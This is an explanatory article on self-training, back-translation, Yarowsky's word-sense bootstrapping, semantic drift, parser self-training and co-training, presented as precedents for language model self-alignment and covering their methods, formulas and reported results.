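# Self-training and back-translation as precedents for language model self-alignment

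## Labelled data, unlabelled data and the self-training loop

Self-training is a machine learning method in which a model learns from a small set of examples labelled by people, predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set, and then learns again from its own predictions. Engineers were analysing machines of this kind in the 1960s, and researchers later applied the method to word meanings, parsing, object detection and translation. In back-translation, a related method from machine translation, a model generates the input of each training example and the output is real human text. Since about 2022, researchers have applied both ideas to large language models under the name self-alignment, in which the model writes, scores or selects much of the data that shapes its behaviour. The older methods are a useful guide because researchers spent decades finding out when training on its own predictions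 improves a model and when it only makes the model more confident in its mistakes.

A labelled example is an input *x* paired with an output *y* that a person has attached to it, such as a photograph with the name of what it shows, a sentence with its translation, or a question with a good answer. An unlabelled example is the input alone. Supervised learning uses only labelled examples. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) places it halfway between supervised and unsupervised learning.

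People use self-training because labelling data takes skilled people's time, while unlabelled text and images are plentiful. In one translation experiment, discussed further below, researchers trained on 100,000 sentence pairs and had more than three million other English sentences whose translations they had hidden to imitate scarcity. In a language model experiment, researchers had 3,200 question-and-answer pairs and about 502,000 passages of web text. The small human-made set that starts such a process is called the seed data.

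### The loop

He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, write the classic procedure out as an algorithm. With *L* for the seed data and *U* for the unlabelled inputs, it runs:

1. Train a model on *L*.
2. Apply the model to the inputs in *U*, which yields a predicted output for each.
3. Select some of these input-and-prediction pairs; call the selection *S*.
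4. Train a new model on *S* and *L* together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model, and stop when the results settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

The model that produces the predictions is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. In the next round the student becomes the teacher. A prediction that stands in for a true label is a pseudo-label. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, gives the student's objective as a sum of two parts:

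$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \sum_{(x,\,y)\in L} \ell\big(y, G(x)\big) \;+\; \sum_{\tilde{x}\in U} \ell\big(\tilde{y}, G(\tilde{x})\big), \qquad \tilde{y} = F(\tilde{x})$$

Here *F* is the teacher, *G* is the student, and ℓ is a penalty for disagreement. The two sums have the same form, so the student is penalised as much for disagreeing with the teacher's guess as for disagreeing with a human label. If a teacher trained on 500 human-labelled examples is right 80% of the time and labels 10,000 new inputs, the student trains on 2,000 wrong labels, four for every human-labelled example.

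Step 3 therefore filters the pseudo-labels. Most versions keep only the predictions in which the teacher has high confidence. Shi's formulation discards an example if the highest probability the teacher assigns to any label falls below a threshold κ. According to *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the method, the usual rule for classifiers is a threshold on the margin, the raw output score used as a measure of confidence. Some algorithms also remove a pseudo-label from the training set if confidence in it later drops. But filtering is optional. He et al. kept every pseudo-label, trained the student on those alone, and then fine-tuned it on the real pairs. In their translation tests, this worked as well as or better than mixing the two sets.

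The self-training loop can be used with any kind of model. Zhu's *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey* (December 2007 version) calls it a wrapper for this reason, and recommends it when the existing classifier is complicated and hard to modify. However, the loop's effect on a model depends on the learning method inside, and Zhu finds this effect hard to analyse in general.

The usual early reference is an engineering paper. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that had to detect one fixed but unknown pattern turning up at random. The "taught" version, which had a teacher to learn from, converged with probability one to the best possible detector, a filter matched to the pattern. Scudder then built an "untaught" version by feeding the machine its own output in place of the teacher. It did not converge to the matched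 filter, but he calculated that in any practical case it would perform almost as well, and he compared the theory with a simulation. Both halves of that result are of interest: learning from one's own output costs something even in the limit, and the cost can be small. The task was about as simple as a recognition task can be, however, and nothing in the analysis promises a small cost for writing paragraphs. (The vocabulary has shifted since. Scudder's teacher stood outside the machine; today's teacher is the machine.)

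### Terms from translation and from language models

Much of the evidence on self-training comes from machine translation, where the labelled data is a parallel corpus of sentences paired with their translations. The unlabelled data is ordinary text in a single language, which is far more plentiful.

Translation researchers mostly report results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. A program counts how many of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the machine's translation also occur in a human reference translation. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and applies a penalty if the output is too short. If the reference is "the boat left the harbour at dawn" and the machine produces "the boat left the port at dawn", the matches are 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 quadruples. The score is about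 49, although most readers would accept the translation. BLEU thus measures how closely a translation resembles one particular wording. The score is close to meaningless as a grade, but it is useful for comparing systems on the same test sentences, where a gain of one or two points counts as a real result.

Language models need three more terms. A *base model* is a model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It has picked up a great deal about language and the world but has no particular tendency to answer when someone asks it something; it continues text. *Instruction tuning* is the further training that changes this. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good completion, and train the model to predict each word of the completion from the instruction and the words before it:

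$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1,\dots,I_m, C_1,\dots,C_{j-1})$$

where *I* stands for the words of the instruction and *C* for those of the completion. Only the completion appears under the sum. The model reads the instruction and does not, in the standard version, practise writing it.

*Self-alignment* concerns where those pairs come from. They usually come from human annotators, who are slow and expensive, or from a more powerful model whose answers the developers copy, which is called distillation. In self-alignment, the model being improved generates or selects most of the data itself, starting from little human supervision. In the experiment with 3,200 human pairs and half a million web passages, reported in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote an instruction for each passage and then chose among the resulting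 pairs. The distinction between self-alignment and distillation matters for any claim of self-improvement, because a student that copies a stronger model can improve by drawing on that model's knowledge.

### Four questions

Suppose a developer wants more training pairs for a model that answers questions about baking. One way is to collect a question that somebody really asked, "Why does bread dough rise?", and let the model write the answer. Another is to take a passage from a baker's website on how to judge whether dough has risen enough, and let the model write the question to which the passage would be a fair reply, perhaps "How do I know when my dough is ready for the oven?" On paper both are pairs of a question and an answer, half human and half synthetic. Four questions bring out how much they differ, and they apply to any method of this family:

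- Which side of the pair is machine-made?
- Who selects the examples?
- Where does new information enter?
- What stops errors from growing?

When the model writes the answer, the student learns to produce the model's words. If the answer credits bread's rise to salt, the student trains on that falsehood as though it were a fact. When the model instead writes a question to go with a baker's explanation of why bread rises, the student learns to produce the baker's words. A bad question still does harm. Pairing the explanation with "How long should I knead?" would teach the student to reply off the point, although a person would still have written every sentence of the reply. This asymmetry depends on a training objective that penalises only errors in the output, as Li and colleagues' did. Shi has proposed a variant of instruction tuning that extends the penalty to the instruction, so the student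 would also learn to write the machine-made question.

A person, an outside program or a confidence score can select which examples to keep, or all of them can be kept. Li and colleagues had the model rate each candidate pair on a five-point scale. This costs little, but the model judging the pairs was trained on the same few thousand examples as the model writing them. If it has learned that salt makes dough rise, there is no obvious reason to expect it to mark down an answer that repeats the error.

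The model-written answer can contain only what the model could already produce, and the human question adds a little new information about what people want to know. The baker's passage may hold facts and turns of phrase that the model never absorbed. He et al. draw this contrast for translation. In self-training, the target sentences come from the model's own predictions, whereas in back-translation, real target sentences can help the system write more fluently, and the separate model that translates in the reverse direction may be a further source of knowledge.

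Researchers limit errors in self-training in several ways. Training on the seed data in every round pulls the student back towards human labels. Thresholds remove doubtful examples. Some researchers add noise to the student's inputs, and some mark synthetic examples so that the student can tell them from human-labelled ones; Li and colleagues added one fixed sentence to the seed pairs and a different one to the web-derived pairs. None of these checks catches an error that the teacher makes with confidence. In a survey, Zhu notes that a classification mistake can reinforce itself, a tendency now called confirmation bias. The usual advice in classification was to try self-training only when a good fraction of the teacher's predictions are correct.

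### How can a model learn from its own output?

The data-processing inequality, from information theory, gives a respectable reason to expect self-training not to work. It states that if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* cannot carry more information about *X* than *Y* does. If *X* is the truth about some subject, *Y* the trained model and *Z* the text the model writes, then the text can hold no more information about the subject than the model already held. Huang, Block et al. (2024) raise this difficulty in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, about models that improve on their own generations. He et al. encountered it in practice when three rounds of self-training raised their translation system's score by 3 BLEU points, although, as they remark, "no new information seems to be injected".

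*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* mentions a case where the unlabelled data has no effect at all. Suppose the learning method picks, from a fixed set of classifiers, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its training data, and the best classifier makes 2 mistakes on 20 labelled examples. It then labels 1,000 new inputs, which join the training set. Its total is still 2, because the new labels are its own predictions. Every other classifier in the set made at least 2 mistakes on the original 20, so none can have a lower total, and retraining gives no reason to replace the first classifier.

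The conclusion changes if the learning method looks for the widest possible gap between the classes, because such a method will shift its boundary away from the new points, into regions with few of them. This helps if the classes form clusters with few points between them. Handwritten zeros and ones do, because a shape halfway between the two would be a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes. The unlabelled inputs supply the information that the inequality seemed to rule out, because they are real data about the world even though their labels are guesses. This information is useful only if the distribution of inputs is related to the right outputs. Zhu attributes the gains to "good matching of problem structure with model assumption". His counterexample is a pair of heavily overlapping classes, where the true boundary runs through the densest region, so a method that avoids dense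 regions does badly. He adds that few such failures appear in the literature, presumably because of publication bias, so the published successes probably make the method look better than it is.

This explanation covers less for a language model that answers prompts, because a list of questions contains little information about the answers. Huang and colleagues propose that the gain is computational. In their account, the model has "hidden knowledge" that it rarely expresses, because judging a response is easier than producing a good one. They call extracting this knowledge sharpening. Suppose a model answers a short factual question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of ten wrong answers 6% of the time. For many such questions, we draw fifty answers, keep the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and train the model on the answers we kept. The trained model then nearly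 always answers questions of this kind correctly on its first attempt, although the procedure added no outside information. But if the right answer had a probability of 30% and a popular misconception 40%, the same procedure would almost eliminate the right answer.

Success therefore depends on whether the model's preferred answers are the good ones. Huang and colleagues accept that this is not clear in advance. Their evidence comes from earlier self-improvement methods and from their own test of seven models on six tasks, where choosing the likeliest of 50 sampled answers often beat the ordinary method of taking the most probable word at each step. Training some of the models on the chosen answers also improved performance.

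## Yarowsky's bootstrapping algorithm and semantic drift

On one older and much smaller problem, a model's preferred answers were nearly always right. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) describes a program that identifies which sense of an ambiguous word a writer meant, such as whether a "plant" was a living thing or a factory, or a "crane" a bird or a machine. The standard approach needed thousands of hand-labelled sentences, and the 37,232 labelled examples behind Yarowsky's experiments had taken three years to make. His program could start from one or two words that indicated each sense. The method, which researchers usually call bootstrapping, is the self-training loop with a particular classifier. The paper won the Association for Computational Linguistics' 25-year test-of-time award in 2020.

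### How the program labels "plant"

Yarowsky relied on two regularities of language. The first, which he called one sense per collocation, is that the words near a word (its collocations) usually indicate its sense. For example, "plant" next to "assembly" means a factory. The second, one sense per discourse, is that a word seldom changes its sense within a document. In the hand-labelled examples, an ambiguous word that occurred more than once in a document had the document's majority sense 99.8% of the time.

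The program first collects every sentence that contains the target word. For "plant", it found 7,538. Yarowsky chose "life" as the seed word for living plants and "manufacturing" for factories. The program gave the living sense to the 82 sentences that contained "life" and the factory sense to the 106 that contained "manufacturing", leaving the other 7,350 (98%) unlabelled.

It then looks for other words that separate the 82 from the 106, and scores each clue *c* with a log-likelihood ratio:

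$$\text{score}(c) = \log \frac{P(\text{living} \mid c)}{P(\text{factory} \mid c)}$$

A large positive score favours the living sense, and a large negative score favours the factory sense. The program sorts the clues by absolute score, largest first, into a decision list. To classify a sentence, it uses only the first clue on the list that the sentence contains. Adding up the scores would count much the same evidence twice when clues often occur together, as "animal" and "species" do.

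Suppose, with invented counts, that "species" occurs in 20 of the labelled sentences, all about living plants, and "equipment" in 31, of which 30 are about factories. The ratio for "species" is 20 to 0, which has no finite logarithm, so the program adds a small amount to each count. Yarowsky's adjustment varied with the type of clue, but this example adds 0.1 to every count. "Species" then scores ln(20.1/0.1) = 5.3 for the living sense, and "equipment" scores ln(30.1/1.1) = 3.3 for the factory sense. A sentence about equipment for moving rare plant species contains both clues, and the program labels it as living because "species" is higher on the list.

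These scores correspond to probabilities of 99.5% and 96.5%. If the confidence threshold is 97%, the program adds every unlabelled sentence whose highest-ranked clue is "species" to the training set, but does not yet add a sentence whose only clue is "equipment". It then retrains on the enlarged set, which yields new clues and better estimates for the old ones, and classifies everything again. In Yarowsky's run, the score of "equipment" rose from 4.70 in the first list to 9.54 in the last. By then "plant growth" was at the top of the list, and both seed words had fallen from the top.

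A sentence whose probability falls below the threshold loses its label and returns to the unlabelled pool, where it may later receive the other label. For example, the seed word "life" would at first place a sentence about a nuclear plant near the end of its working life among the living plants. But by the final list "nuclear plant" is one of the strongest clues for the factory sense, so the sentence would probably be relabelled. Some wrong clues become too well established to be corrected this way, so Yarowsky also widened the window of neighbouring words once the labels had settled, and varied the threshold at random.

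The program can also use the other occurrences of a word in the same document to correct labels and find new clues. In one document, it had labelled three uses of "plant" with the living sense and a fourth, in "plant parts", with the factory sense, so it changed the fourth to match the majority. When a document mentions plant and animal life in one sentence and plant cells in another, the program copies the living label to the second sentence, and "cell" becomes evidence for that sense. If the labels within a document disagree badly, the program can withdraw all of them.

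### Why it nearly matched hand labelling

Yarowsky tested the method on twelve words with two senses each. Always guessing the more common sense would have been right 63.9% of the time on average, while the same kind of decision list trained on hand-labelled sentences reached 96.1%. Bootstrapping reached 95.5% when a person spent a couple of minutes per word marking which sense each of 30 to 60 suggested neighbours belonged to. With seeds taken automatically from dictionary definitions, it reached 94.8%, and adding the document rule on every pass raised this to 96.5%. The supervised classifier did not use the document rule, so the fairer comparison is 95.5% against 96.1%, a small gap given how little labelling bootstrapping needed.

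This worked mainly because language is redundant. Most sentences about living plants contain several clues to that sense, so the program could learn that "species" was a clue from sentences that also contained "life", then use it to label sentences that contained neither seed word. The new information came from 7,350 real sentences, which showed which words tend to occur together. Redundancy also made mistakes easier to reverse, because a sentence with one misleading clue usually had others that pointed to the correct sense.

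The seeds could be narrow as long as they were accurate, but weak seeds led to poor results on the word "sake". With one seed word for each sense, benefit and drink, the program scored 59.6%, far below the 82.8% that comes from always guessing the more common sense. With seeds from a dictionary definition, the same loop scored 95.8%.

The task also suited the method. The bird and machine senses of "crane" share few neighbouring words, but the company and building senses of "bank" share many. Yarowsky's results don't show that the method would work for distinctions as fine as the one for "bank".

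### What the algorithm optimises

Yarowsky showed that the procedure worked without identifying a quantity that it improves. Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, found one for several close variants. For each sentence *x*, let φ be the current label written as probabilities. If the program has labelled the sentence, all the probability is on one sense, and if it hasn't, the probability is spread equally. Let π be the classifier's prediction. The objective is to minimise

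$$H = \sum_{x} \big[\, H(\phi_x) + D(\phi_x \,\|\, \pi_x) \,\big]$$

where the first term measures how undecided the label is and the second how far the prediction is from the label. With two senses, an unlabelled sentence without any useful clue costs ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the classifier then comes to favour the living sense with 90% probability. Labelling the sentence as living reduces its cost to 0.11, and labelling it as a factory would raise the cost to 2.30. Giving each sentence the label that the classifier favours therefore lowers *H*, and so does retraining the classifier to fit the labels. Abney proved that alternating these steps lowers *H* on each pass until it reaches a critical point, where the slope of *H* is zero.

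The formula depends on the true senses only through the seed labels, which Abney keeps fixed. So the theorem guarantees that the labels and the classifier come to agree, but not that they are correct.

The proof also needs a different algorithm from Yarowsky's. In Abney's version, a labelled sentence may change its label but can never become unlabelled again. The threshold falls to chance level, which is 50% for two senses, because a fixed higher one can stop the loop before it reaches a minimum. Abney notes that lowering the threshold gradually would also work. The classifier averages its clues instead of using only the strongest. Some variants closer to the original reduce only an upper bound on *H*, and Abney could prove nothing about Yarowsky's exact procedure. Yarowsky used the high threshold and the option of withdrawing a label to escape early errors, so Abney's analysis better explains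 why such a loop converges than why it reaches the right answers. *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm* later extended Abney's results, using a broader definition of cross-entropy, but it too concerns what the variants optimise.

Abney's analysis of agreement between clues is more informative about accuracy. He showed that the classifier's uncertainty about a sentence cannot exceed the sum of two terms, one measuring how undecided each clue is and the other how much the clues disagree. This bound formalizes the redundancy that Yarowsky relied on. Unlike the theory of co-training, it does not assume that the clues are independent.

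### When the word list changes its meaning

In Yarowsky's task, the two senses compete for every sentence. A program that collects members of a single category has no such competition. Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, built one to compile lists of locations, companies or weapons from unlabelled text. It starts with a few seed words and finds the phrase pattern that best picks them out. Everything else that the pattern picks out goes on the list, and the longer list determines the next pattern. The score of a pattern is

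$$\text{score} = \frac{F}{N}\,\log_2 F$$

where *N* is the number of different phrases it picks out and *F* is the number of those that count as known members of the category.

Riloff and Jones ran this method on 1,500 news articles about terrorism, with ten location seeds including "Bolivia", "city" and "region". The first pattern was "headquartered in X", which worked well. The fifth was "shot in X". It picked out twelve phrases, five of them known locations, so it scored 5/12 × log₂ 5, or about 0.97. The algorithm then added the other seven phrases to the list of locations. Two were places, the town of Jauja and a central square, but the rest were "head", "back", "left side", "air" and "clash". After that, a pattern that picked out body parts would score as if it had found locations.

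Semantic drift occurs when a machine-built list moves away from the meaning of its seeds because wrong or ambiguous entries bring in more entries like themselves. For example, a list of women's names that includes Florence and Charlotte may then fill with cities. Drift is a form of confirmation bias that is easy to see, because anyone can read the list and notice the entries that don't belong.

Riloff and Jones's remedy was to keep only five entries from each run of the inner loop, the ones that the largest number of different patterns had picked out. The program discarded everything else, added those five to the seeds, and started again. It did this 50 times. The table gives the share of entries that they judged correct when they read the lists. The last column is the difference between the totals after 40 and 50 rounds.

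| Category | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds | Added in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (web pages) | 25 of 32 | 52 of 65 | 95 of 206 | 9 of 43 |
| Job titles (web pages) | 22 of 31 | 63 of 81 | 107 of 231 | 6 of 50 |
| Locations (web pages) | 46 of 50 | 88 of 100 | 191 of 250 | 28 of 50 |
| Locations (news) | 32 of 50 | 66 of 100 | 158 of 250 | 31 of 50 |
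| Weapons (news) | 31 of 44 | 68 of 94 | 124 of 244 | 23 of 50 |

The weapons list was 51% correct, an improvement on two earlier attempts that reached 17% and 36%. But the web lists of companies and job titles were quickly becoming less accurate by the end, when only 6 of the last 50 job titles were right. Drift may not be the whole explanation, because the program kept adding entries whether or not good candidates were left, and the web pages contained a limited number of job titles. Locations are more plentiful in the news text, and that list stayed about 63% correct.

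Curran and colleagues, who gave semantic drift its name in 2007, proposed restoring the competition inherent in Yarowsky's task. Their method, Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping, learns several categories in parallel and assumes that they do not overlap. The categories then constrain one another, as Murphy and Curran explain in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. If the program is collecting cities alongside women's names, a phrase that qualifies for both lists is suspect, and so is a pattern that picks out members of both. The program can drop "Florence" before it does any damage. This loses a valid woman's name, but the loss is small because there are thousands of others to find.

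The Coupled Pattern Learner, which Andrew Carlson, Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed around 2010, extended the idea by learning relations as well as categories. Its designers specified which categories exclude each other and what kind of thing each relation connects. For example, "is mayor of" has to connect a person to a city, so the pair "Boston" and "Tuesday" fails the check however often a pattern picks it out. The learner became one component of NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which read web pages continuously and added to its own store of facts. Other components used different evidence, such as lists and tables on web pages, and NELL required less confidence from any one component when several proposed the same fact.

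These constraints are a kind of human supervision. People write them once, and the program applies them to everything it collects, which takes much less work than checking the entries. But they stop only the kinds of drift that somebody has anticipated. A program that learned locations, weapons and companies together could still accept "head" as a location unless somebody thought to add a category for parts of the body.

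### Parsing and the second judge

A parser takes a sentence and produces its grammatical structure as a tree of nested phrases. This is much harder to get right than choosing between two senses of a word, and early attempts to self-train parsers failed. In 1997 Charniak trained a parser on hand-annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, used it to parse 30 million more words from the same newspaper, and retrained it on both sets of sentences, but the new parser was no better. In 2003 Steedman and colleagues tried a more gradual version, adding 30 sentences per round over many rounds, and found no significant gain.

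McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, changed how the program chose its labels. Their parser proposed its 50 most probable trees for a sentence, and a separate model, the reranker, chose one of them using about 1.3 million features of the trees, many of which the parser could not take into account. The researchers began with about 40,000 annotated sentences and added up to two million unannotated ones from the *Los Angeles Times*, then retrained the parser in two ways, on its own top-ranked trees or on the trees the reranker had chosen.

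They measured accuracy with the f-score, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the parser finds. The parser alone started at 90.3. Training on its own first choices lowered its score to 90.0 after a million added sentences, and no amount of added text raised it above 90.3. Training on the reranker's choices raised it to 91.0. With extra weight on the human annotations, the complete system improved from 91.3 to 92.1 on the final test.

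The reranker was trained on the same newspaper sentences as the parser and used the parser's probability as one of its features, so it added no new human labels and was far from independent of the parser. Its advantage was that it assessed the trees differently.

A follow-up, *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2008), found that a reranker always helped self-training, but that the parser could improve without one when it had little human data. With only a tenth of the annotated sentences, the parser improved from 85.8 to 87.7 by training on its own first choices, and to 88.4 by training on the reranker's choices. This counts against the idea that self-training starts to work once the teacher is good enough, since the weaker parser benefited from its own labels and the stronger one did not.

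The 2008 paper also tested whether the reranker helps because it uses information the parser lacks. When the researchers restricted the reranker to features that roughly duplicated the parser's own, the self-trained system scored 90.4 on one test section. It scored 91.1 with only the remaining features and 91.3 with all of them. This is some evidence that the additional information helps, but they used the same restricted reranker to choose the final trees in the test, so some of the difference may come from a weaker reranker at test time rather than from worse training labels.

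The gains were modest and uneven. In the 2006 analysis, the old and new parsers did equally well on 66% of the sentences. Where the trees changed, they improved only slightly more than half the time. Self-training helped most with sentences that put familiar words into new pairs, and the extra newspaper text contained about 4.8 million pairs of adjacent words that the annotated sentences lacked. It didn't help with unknown words, although nearly everyone had expected it to because the parser's vocabulary grew from about 40,000 words to 266,000.

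## Co-training and the need for independent errors

The reranker that made self-training work for parsers probably helped because it scored each tree based on evidence the parser did not use. Eight years earlier, *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) had introduced a method built on the same idea and proved that it works under certain conditions. In co-training, two classifiers learn from different descriptions of the same examples, and each supplies labels for the other.

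### Two views of a web page

Blum and Mitchell wanted a program to find course home pages on the websites of computer science departments. They described each page by the words on it and by the words of the links that point to it from other pages. Each description is a view, a set of features that could predict the label by itself given enough labelled data. The word "handouts" on a page suggests a course, and so does a link that reads "CS 101 syllabus". Different people often write the page and the link, so there is some reason to hope that a page with misleading text will have a helpful link.

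They had 1,051 hand-labelled pages from four universities, 22% of them course pages. They held back 263 for testing, gave the program the labels of 12 (three course pages and nine others), and hid the labels of the other 776. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages at random.
2. Train one classifier on the page words of the labelled set and another on its link words.
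3. Let each classifier pick from the pool the one page that it most confidently labels as a course page and the three that it most confidently labels as something else.
4. Add these pages to the labelled set with the labels the classifiers gave them, refill the pool, and return to step 2. Stop after 30 rounds.

Thirty rounds add as many as 240 machine-labelled pages, or 20 for each human-labelled one. Choosing from a small pool worked better than choosing from all the unlabelled pages, presumably because it made the classifiers pick more typical examples. The table gives error rates averaged over five random divisions of the pages. The third classifier multiplies the probabilities from the other two.

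| Classifier | Trained on 12 labelled pages | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page words | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link words | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Co-training reduced the combined classifier's mistakes on the 263 test pages from about 29 to about 13. The link classifier hardly improved, and Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express a good rule. They compared co-training only with training on the 12 labelled pages, not with ordinary self-training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having a second view.

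### What the theorem requires

Blum and Mitchell's theorem rests on two premises about the views. One is sufficiency: some rule based on the page words alone gives the right label for every page, and so does some rule based on the link words alone. The other is conditional independence: among pages with the same label, the words on a page give no information about the words in its links. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two views and *y* is the label, then

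$$P(x_1 \mid x_2, y) = P(x_1 \mid y) \quad\text{and}\quad P(x_2 \mid x_1, y) = P(x_2 \mid y)$$

If both premises hold, a program can start from a weak clue in one view and learn an accurate classifier for the other from unlabelled examples alone. The clue has to occur reasonably often and predict the label better than chance, and the method used to train the classifier has to tolerate random errors in the labels.

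Suppose, with invented numbers, that "handouts" appears on 10% of pages and that 60% of those are course pages, against 22% overall. As a labeller, the word is terrible. It misses 73% of the course pages and wrongly marks 5% of the others. Write *p* for the overall share of course pages, *c* for the share of pages with the clue, and *q* for the share of those that are course pages. The two error rates add up to

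$$\left(1-\frac{qc}{p}\right)+\frac{(1-q)\,c}{1-p} \;=\; 1-\frac{c\,(q-p)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

which is 0.78 here. Blum and Mitchell proved that learning succeeds if this sum is less than 1, and it always is when *q* is greater than *p*.

Suppose, for example, that "syllabus" appears in the links to 40% of course pages and 2% of other pages. Because the views are independent, these rates also hold among the pages mislabeled using "handouts". About 25% of the pages with "handouts" will therefore have "syllabus" in their links, compared with 9% of the pages without "handouts". The link classifier can learn that "syllabus" indicates a course even though its training labels missed nearly three-quarters of the courses.

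Now suppose independence fails because the other pages with "handouts" are all workshop pages, and their links all contain "workshop". Then "workshop" appears in the links to 40% of the pages that the clue marks as courses, and it looks like better evidence of a course than "syllabus". The link classifier will label other workshop pages as courses, and the page classifier will train on them in the next round. The clue's error rate is the same as before, but its errors now follow a pattern that the link classifier can learn.

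If the two views are identical, unlabelled examples may not help at all, because a label can spread only between examples with the same text. With distinct views, it can spread further. Sufficiency implies that two pages with the same link text must have the same label, so a label on one page spreads to the other, and then to any page that matches the second in either page text or link text. Blum and Mitchell point out that Yarowsky's program fits this scheme, with the document as one view and the neighbouring words as the other.

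Blum and Mitchell remark that the independence assumption is "not really so plausible after all", because of how much it implies. If it holds exactly, only four ways of labelling the data are consistent with both views: the correct one, its exact reverse, all "yes" and all "no". The unlabelled data then nearly settles the answer, and the clue is needed only to choose among the four.

### When two judges agree

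The value of independence is easiest to see with two judges who answer yes/no questions and are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. They agree on 68%, and the agreed answers are right 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the second judge adds nothing. In between, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their errors:

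$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.64 + 0.16\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes about 60% of the second judge's benefit. The judges also agree more often, so a developer who tracked only agreement would think the system was improving.

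Measuring agreement between two judges needs no labels, and agreement is a sound guide to their accuracy if their errors are independent. If their error rates are *a* and *b*, both below one half, they disagree at a rate of *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). This equals *a* + *b*(1 − 2*a*), which is at least *a* and, by symmetry, at least *b*. Two judges who disagree on 10% of questions must therefore each be wrong at most 10% of the time, and about 5% if they are equally good. But two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time also disagree on 10% of questions if the correlation between their errors is about 0.69. Because the agreement rate is the same in both cases, labelled examples are needed to distinguish them.

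### Co-training on real data

Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, tested the independence premise by building data that satisfied it. They joined unrelated newsgroup posts in pairs, so that within a class one half of an example gave no information about the other half. Starting from a handful of labelled examples, co-training reached an error rate of about 4%. Expectation-maximisation, which gives every unlabelled example a probability for each label and ignores the division into views, reached about 9%. On Blum and Mitchell's web pages, where independence holds only roughly, expectation-maximisation did slightly better than co-training. They also found that when a dataset has no natural division, dividing it artificially can work better than leaving it undivided.

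*When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?* (Du, Ling and Zhou, 2010) examines how often co-training works when the two views are created by splitting a single set of features. Du, Ling and Zhou randomly split the features of each of 30 standard datasets into two halves, 20 times. For each split they measured how far a classifier fell short of perfect accuracy (a test of sufficiency) and how much better than chance one half could predict the other's features within a class (a test of independence). Co-training always beat training on the labelled examples alone when the first number was below 0.08 and the second below 0.22, but only two datasets produced such a split. Overall, random splits clearly improved results on five datasets, made no clear difference on 17, and worsened results on eight.

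Two extreme cases show how sufficiency affects co-training. On a breast cancer dataset, any single feature predicted the label with more than 79% accuracy, and co-training helped on all 20 splits. On a dataset of chess endgames, most single features were right only about 55% of the time, and co-training hurt performance on all 20. Even when a classifier has too little evidence, co-training uses its most confident predictions as labels.

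When Du and colleagues searched for good splits using all the labels in a dataset, co-training won on 13 datasets and lost on one. When they searched using only the small labelled set, it won on eight and lost on five, the same record as expectation-maximisation. This is a problem for co-training because people use it when they have few labels, and with few labels they can't reliably check the method's premises.

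Labelling errors also build up as co-training continues. In *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, Pierce and Cardie (2001) applied co-training to marking simple noun phrases in text, a task that needs far more labelled examples than sorting web pages. Co-training closed 36% of the gap in error between their starting classifiers and classifiers trained on a fully labelled version of the data. After that, the falling quality of the machine-made labels prevented further improvement. They proposed having a person correct the labels as the program produced them.

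Human labelling can be more useful if the program selects which examples people label. In *Selective Sampling + Semi-Supervised Learning = Robust Multi-View Learning*, Muslea and colleagues (2001) combined co-training's two views with a method that asks people to label the most ambiguous examples. They tested the combination on 60 text problems, controlling how correlated the views were and how often they conflicted. It beat four semi-supervised methods without using more labelled data.

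Theorists have since shown that Blum and Mitchell's premise is stronger than necessary. Repeated co-training needs enough examples on which one classifier is confident and right while the other is unsure. Wang and Zhou (2007), in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, proved that co-training can work even without separate views if the two learners differ enough. They also explained that the gains stop after a number of rounds because training on each other's labels makes the learners too similar.

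### One model as writer and grader

*Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (Lang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) applied co-training to large language models in a form close to the original. It paired a large model such as GPT-3, which received each task as a prompt, with a much smaller model trained on the task. The method trained the small model on the large model's confident answers, then used the small model's confident answers to adjust the large one, either by correcting its output probabilities or by tuning vectors added to its prompt. It kept two separately trained networks and improved results on several difficult language-understanding tasks.

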